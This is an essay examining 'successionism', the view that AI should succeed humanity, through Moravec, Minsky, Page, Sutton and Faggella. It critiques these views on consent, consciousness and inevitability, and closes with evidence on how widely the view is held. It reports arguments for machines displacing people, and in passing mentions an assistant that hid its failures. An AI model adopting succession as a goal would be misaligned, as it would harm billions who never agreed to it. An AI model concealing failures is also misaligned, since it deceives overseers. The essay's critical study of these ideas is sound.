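Moravec made this view appealing with the title *Mind Children*, which presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) compares industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. Moravec expected later robots to sense and move like reptiles, then learn like mammals, and eventually reason like people. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

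Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that people could change themselves but could also build "new children" suited to new conditions, according to Elon University's archive of predictions. The archive also records his claim that robots are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. This would be reassuring if true, but the robots would need both the means and a reason to resurrect us, and Moravec could not guarantee either.

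Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, began *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with ageing. Surgeons already replaced worn-out joints and organs, and he expected them eventually to replace every part of the body and brain. He thought a mind would take up little storage space. Experiments on memory suggested that people retain at most about 2 bits a second, so someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Since we would be making ourselves into machines, Minsky saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". Adopting Moravec's image, he answered that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

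Minsky moves too quickly from replacing a person's parts to building new beings. A woman with an artificial hip is still the same woman, but a robot built in a factory with no human past is not her, however much it knows. He also imagines mind-children that think a million times faster than we do, which makes the family resemblance harder to believe. If a parent took ten seconds to answer a question, such a child would feel it had waited nearly four months.

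The comparison with children also leaves out what usually makes it bearable for one generation to replace another. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and the children don't cause their deaths.

### Page, Sutton and the "worthy successor"

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" when the two argued about AI at a party in the mid-2010s. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page believed digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) says Page also called efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense", but that phrase appears in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk as Isaacson's summary of what Page thought. Neither Tegmark's account nor Isaacson's comes from Page himself.

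Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. According to Jacobin, he said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody can set a single policy for all humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, by AI or by people augmented with AI, is inevitable. He thought it could go well or badly, and that people could choose whether to be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them.

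Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, wants any successor to humanity to be a worthy one. According to a *WIRED* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argued at a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025 that advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. *WIRED* also reports that he requires this successor to be conscious and to have *autopoiesis* (Greek for "self-making"), by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generate new kinds of experience. At a later symposium, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asked whether we shouldn't let another torch carry the flame if it could carry it much further.

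### The argument step by step

These writers leave much unsaid, but their case needs something like the following premises.

1. What makes a future valuable is the experience, understanding and creativity in it, whatever species or material they belong to. (Moral)
2. Machines can have these qualities. (Factual)
3. Machines can have far more of them than people do. (Factual, but it takes a moral judgement to say what counts as more)
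4. The machines that people actually build will have them. (Factual)
5. Keeping humans in charge, or alive, would prevent much of this value from ever existing. (Factual)
6. We ought to prefer the future with more value, even if the people now living lose control or die. (Moral)

Someone who accepts all six premises should welcome succession. But a person can accept the first three and still oppose it, because those premises allow people and conscious machines to share the future. Faggella's torch metaphor depends on the fifth premise in particular, because a torch can light another and keep burning.

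### Inevitable and good

Sutton's four steps are all predictions, so they can't show that succession would be good. Everyone now alive will die, but that doesn't make death good or medicine pointless. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, had attacked this way of thinking in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe in it no longer feel responsible for what they build.

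Weizenbaum held that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He objected to computers taking over any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, such as a psychotherapist's. In his view, human intelligence grows out of having a body, a childhood and a need for other people, so any other intelligence, however great, must remain alien to human concerns. This is a good objection to calling robots our children, but a weaker objection to succession in general, because an alien mind could still have a life worth living.

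Sutton's prediction is also less certain than he suggests. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, even though there is no world government. This precedent is encouraging but not conclusive, because inspectors can detect an explosion much more easily than a computer program in a data centre.

He could reply that he is asking how people should feel about something they can't stop, and that resentment may make the outcome worse, because people who expect machines to be enemies may design them badly or treat them cruelly. That is a sensible reason to prepare carefully for the machines, but people can do so without being glad they are coming.

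### A successor that feels nothing

A civilisation of machines might develop medical cures and compose music with no one to benefit from either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland without children. If the machines felt nothing, replacing us with them would destroy almost everything of value by the successionists' own standard.

Minsky dismissed this worry. He thought philosophers who denied that machines could be conscious were assuming a magical spark with no detectable properties. He argued that human thought is flexible because the brain can switch between many ways of representing a problem. If a machine could do the same, he wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious". Perhaps we would, but a machine could do this whether or not it felt anything, and Minsky does not explain how anyone could tell.

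In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so running the right program may not be enough to produce it. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, the most intelligent machines might not be the ones with experiences. Faggella takes this possibility seriously, and one episode of his series is a conversation with the philosopher Susan Schneider entitled *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*.

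A successionist can answer that some uncertainty is acceptable when the potential gain is so large. Let a human future be worth 1, and let a machine future be worth *v* if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. If the chance that they are conscious is *c*, the machine future is worth more on average when

*c* × *v* > 1.

If a machine future would be ten times as valuable, *c* has to exceed 10 per cent. If it would be a thousand times as valuable, a chance of 0.2 per cent is enough. But this makes the argument too easy to win, because anyone can overcome any doubt by promising a larger *v*, which nobody can measure. The formula also compares only two options, when people could instead keep the human future while they tried to find out whether machines were conscious.

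### Nobody asked

Succession would affect more than eight billion people, none of whom has agreed to it. How much their lack of consent matters depends on what succession involves. Moravec did not expect a massacre, and according to the headline of the 1995 *Wired* article, the robots would love us. People might lose control of society but live comfortably, or choose to have fewer children until the last of them died of old age. Killing people to make room for machines would wrong them in a way that a voluntary decline would not.

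In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life in the universe. It is easy to answer no, because a later form could arise long after we had gone, or live beside us. The question is difficult only if the later form removes us, and in that case it matters much more that nobody agreed to the removal than which form comes last.

Defenders of succession can point out that no generation consents to the next one, and that every person on Earth can't have a veto over every technology. The Victorians didn't vote for the society that replaced theirs, and many would have hated it. But they weren't asked to give up the rest of their lives, and their grandchildren could still vote and change course. Succession might be permanent, and we usually demand more consent for a decision when its victims can't recover from it, which is why surgeons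 need a patient's signature.

Consent could also be an argument against permanent human control, because conscious machines, if they existed, would not have agreed to belong to a company. This would be a strong reason to give them rights, or not to create them until people knew how to treat them, but it would not be a reason for their owners to die.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to condemn people who gave little weight to an animal's suffering because the animal was not human. Page extended the word to bias against silicon minds. The charge is fair against someone who would torture a conscious machine for fun. But we can accept that a machine's suffering matters as much as our own without letting machines replace us. Equal concern would also require us to count everything that billions of people would lose if they were replaced.

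To argue from equal concern to succession, Page would also need to claim that a large enough gain for machines outweighs those losses. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, accept such trade-offs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that such impartiality makes it hard to justify even parents' special care for their own children. It cites the physician Paul Farmer, who considered it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his daughter more than other children. Readers who think Farmer was too hard on himself have some reason to doubt that they must be neutral between humanity and its replacements.

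The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and much wiser aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" A successionist will reply that racists have said the same about their own race. The reply shows that loyalty needs limits. Loyalty to humans could not justify deleting conscious machines that already existed and threatened nobody. It could justify declining to create them if doing so would mean losing our own lives, because nobody is wronged when a machine is never created.

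Philosophers disagree about whether it is good to create happy beings who would not otherwise exist. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If he was right, failing to build a trillion happy machines would be no loss. Others think a universe without them would be worse, just as it would have been worse if no human had ever lived. Most of the moral case for succession depends on this second view.

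Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them. They consider a successor only for a situation in which something like an incurable virus has brought us to the brink of extinction. Succession is much easier to justify then, because no humans would be left for machines to displace. Their reasons for preserving humans would also apply to machines that were sentient, conscious and rational, so those reasons rule out replacing humans with machines without implying that humans are superior.

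### The machines companies would actually build

Faggella describes an ideal successor, but companies build the machines that customers and investors will pay for. A company that wants its assistant to write contracts has no commercial reason to make it capable of joy. If selection favors AI that seems useful, as with the smooth assistant that hid its failures, it could also favor AI that seems wise. So someone could agree that a worthy successor should replace us and still oppose every successor that anyone is likely to build.

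Faggella accepts part of this. The outline of *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a recorded conversation with him, includes a segment on succession scenarios to avoid. But avoiding them would require a test of whether a machine was worthy to succeed humanity, and no such test exists. A model that has learned from human writing can describe bliss or grief fluently whether or not it feels anything. Its makers could also train it to claim or deny consciousness.

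One researcher at a major AI company offered a lower standard. He said he would be content "on the cosmic level" if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library that outlasted humanity would also meet this standard, even if no one were left to read its books.

The large stakes that successionists emphasise are a reason to go slowly. Suppose a valuable machine civilisation would last a billion years and that rushing gives a 50 per cent chance of getting one. Waiting a hundred years would lose a ten-millionth of that future. If the wait raised the chance to 51 per cent, the expected value would rise by 2 per cent, about 200,000 times as much as the delay lost. The calculation assumes that people would not destroy themselves in the meantime, and the risk that they would is the best reason a successionist could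 give for haste. But rushing would make sense only if waiting added a risk of disaster about as large as the improvement in the odds.

### How many people believe this?

In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

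Attending did not necessarily mean wanting machines to succeed humanity, and the attendees disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want to preserve some version of humanity by enhancing it. Others wanted our descendants to leave humanity behind, and a biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and let it direct the evolution of both. Reporters could quote only the keynote speakers by name, so it is hard to know how many of the others would defend human extinction in public. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about 100 people attended the earlier San Francisco meeting.

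Vox says the view is no longer fringe and links it to *effective accelerationism*, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is close to successionism. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The investor Marc Andreessen named thinkers from the movement among his "patron saints", but someone can want faster AI because he expects it to make people richer. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this joke about speed doesn't show that he wants machines to succeed humanity.

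In an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price called these people "cheerful apocalyptics" and their view a niche position with influential believers. Sutton told Price that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that he often heard such opinions when AI researchers met socially. He thought that few people held them, but that those few had great influence. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, by contrast, describes what it calls "pro-extinctionist ideology" as fairly widespread in Silicon Valley. Neither Lanier, who works in the industry, nor the Truthdig article, which was written by a committed opponent, gives a count.

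Critics also disagree about whom to count as supporters of replacing humanity. Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) discusses people who would welcome human extinction for the sake of nature alongside people who want to transcend humanity through technology. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls this a false symmetry. The first group wants a world with no creatures like us, while the second wants a world with more intelligence, which many transhumanists hope to live to see. Counting both groups together would greatly exaggerate the support for replacing people with machines.

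No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers, or of the public, whether they would accept replacement by machines with suitable qualities. The 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but not whether they would want machines to succeed us. The nearest evidence about the public is a poll of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. In that poll, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. These answers don't show how many would accept a successor, because some of the 5 per cent presumably want cheaper medicine instead, and some of the 64 per cent might accept a successor that had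 passed every test.
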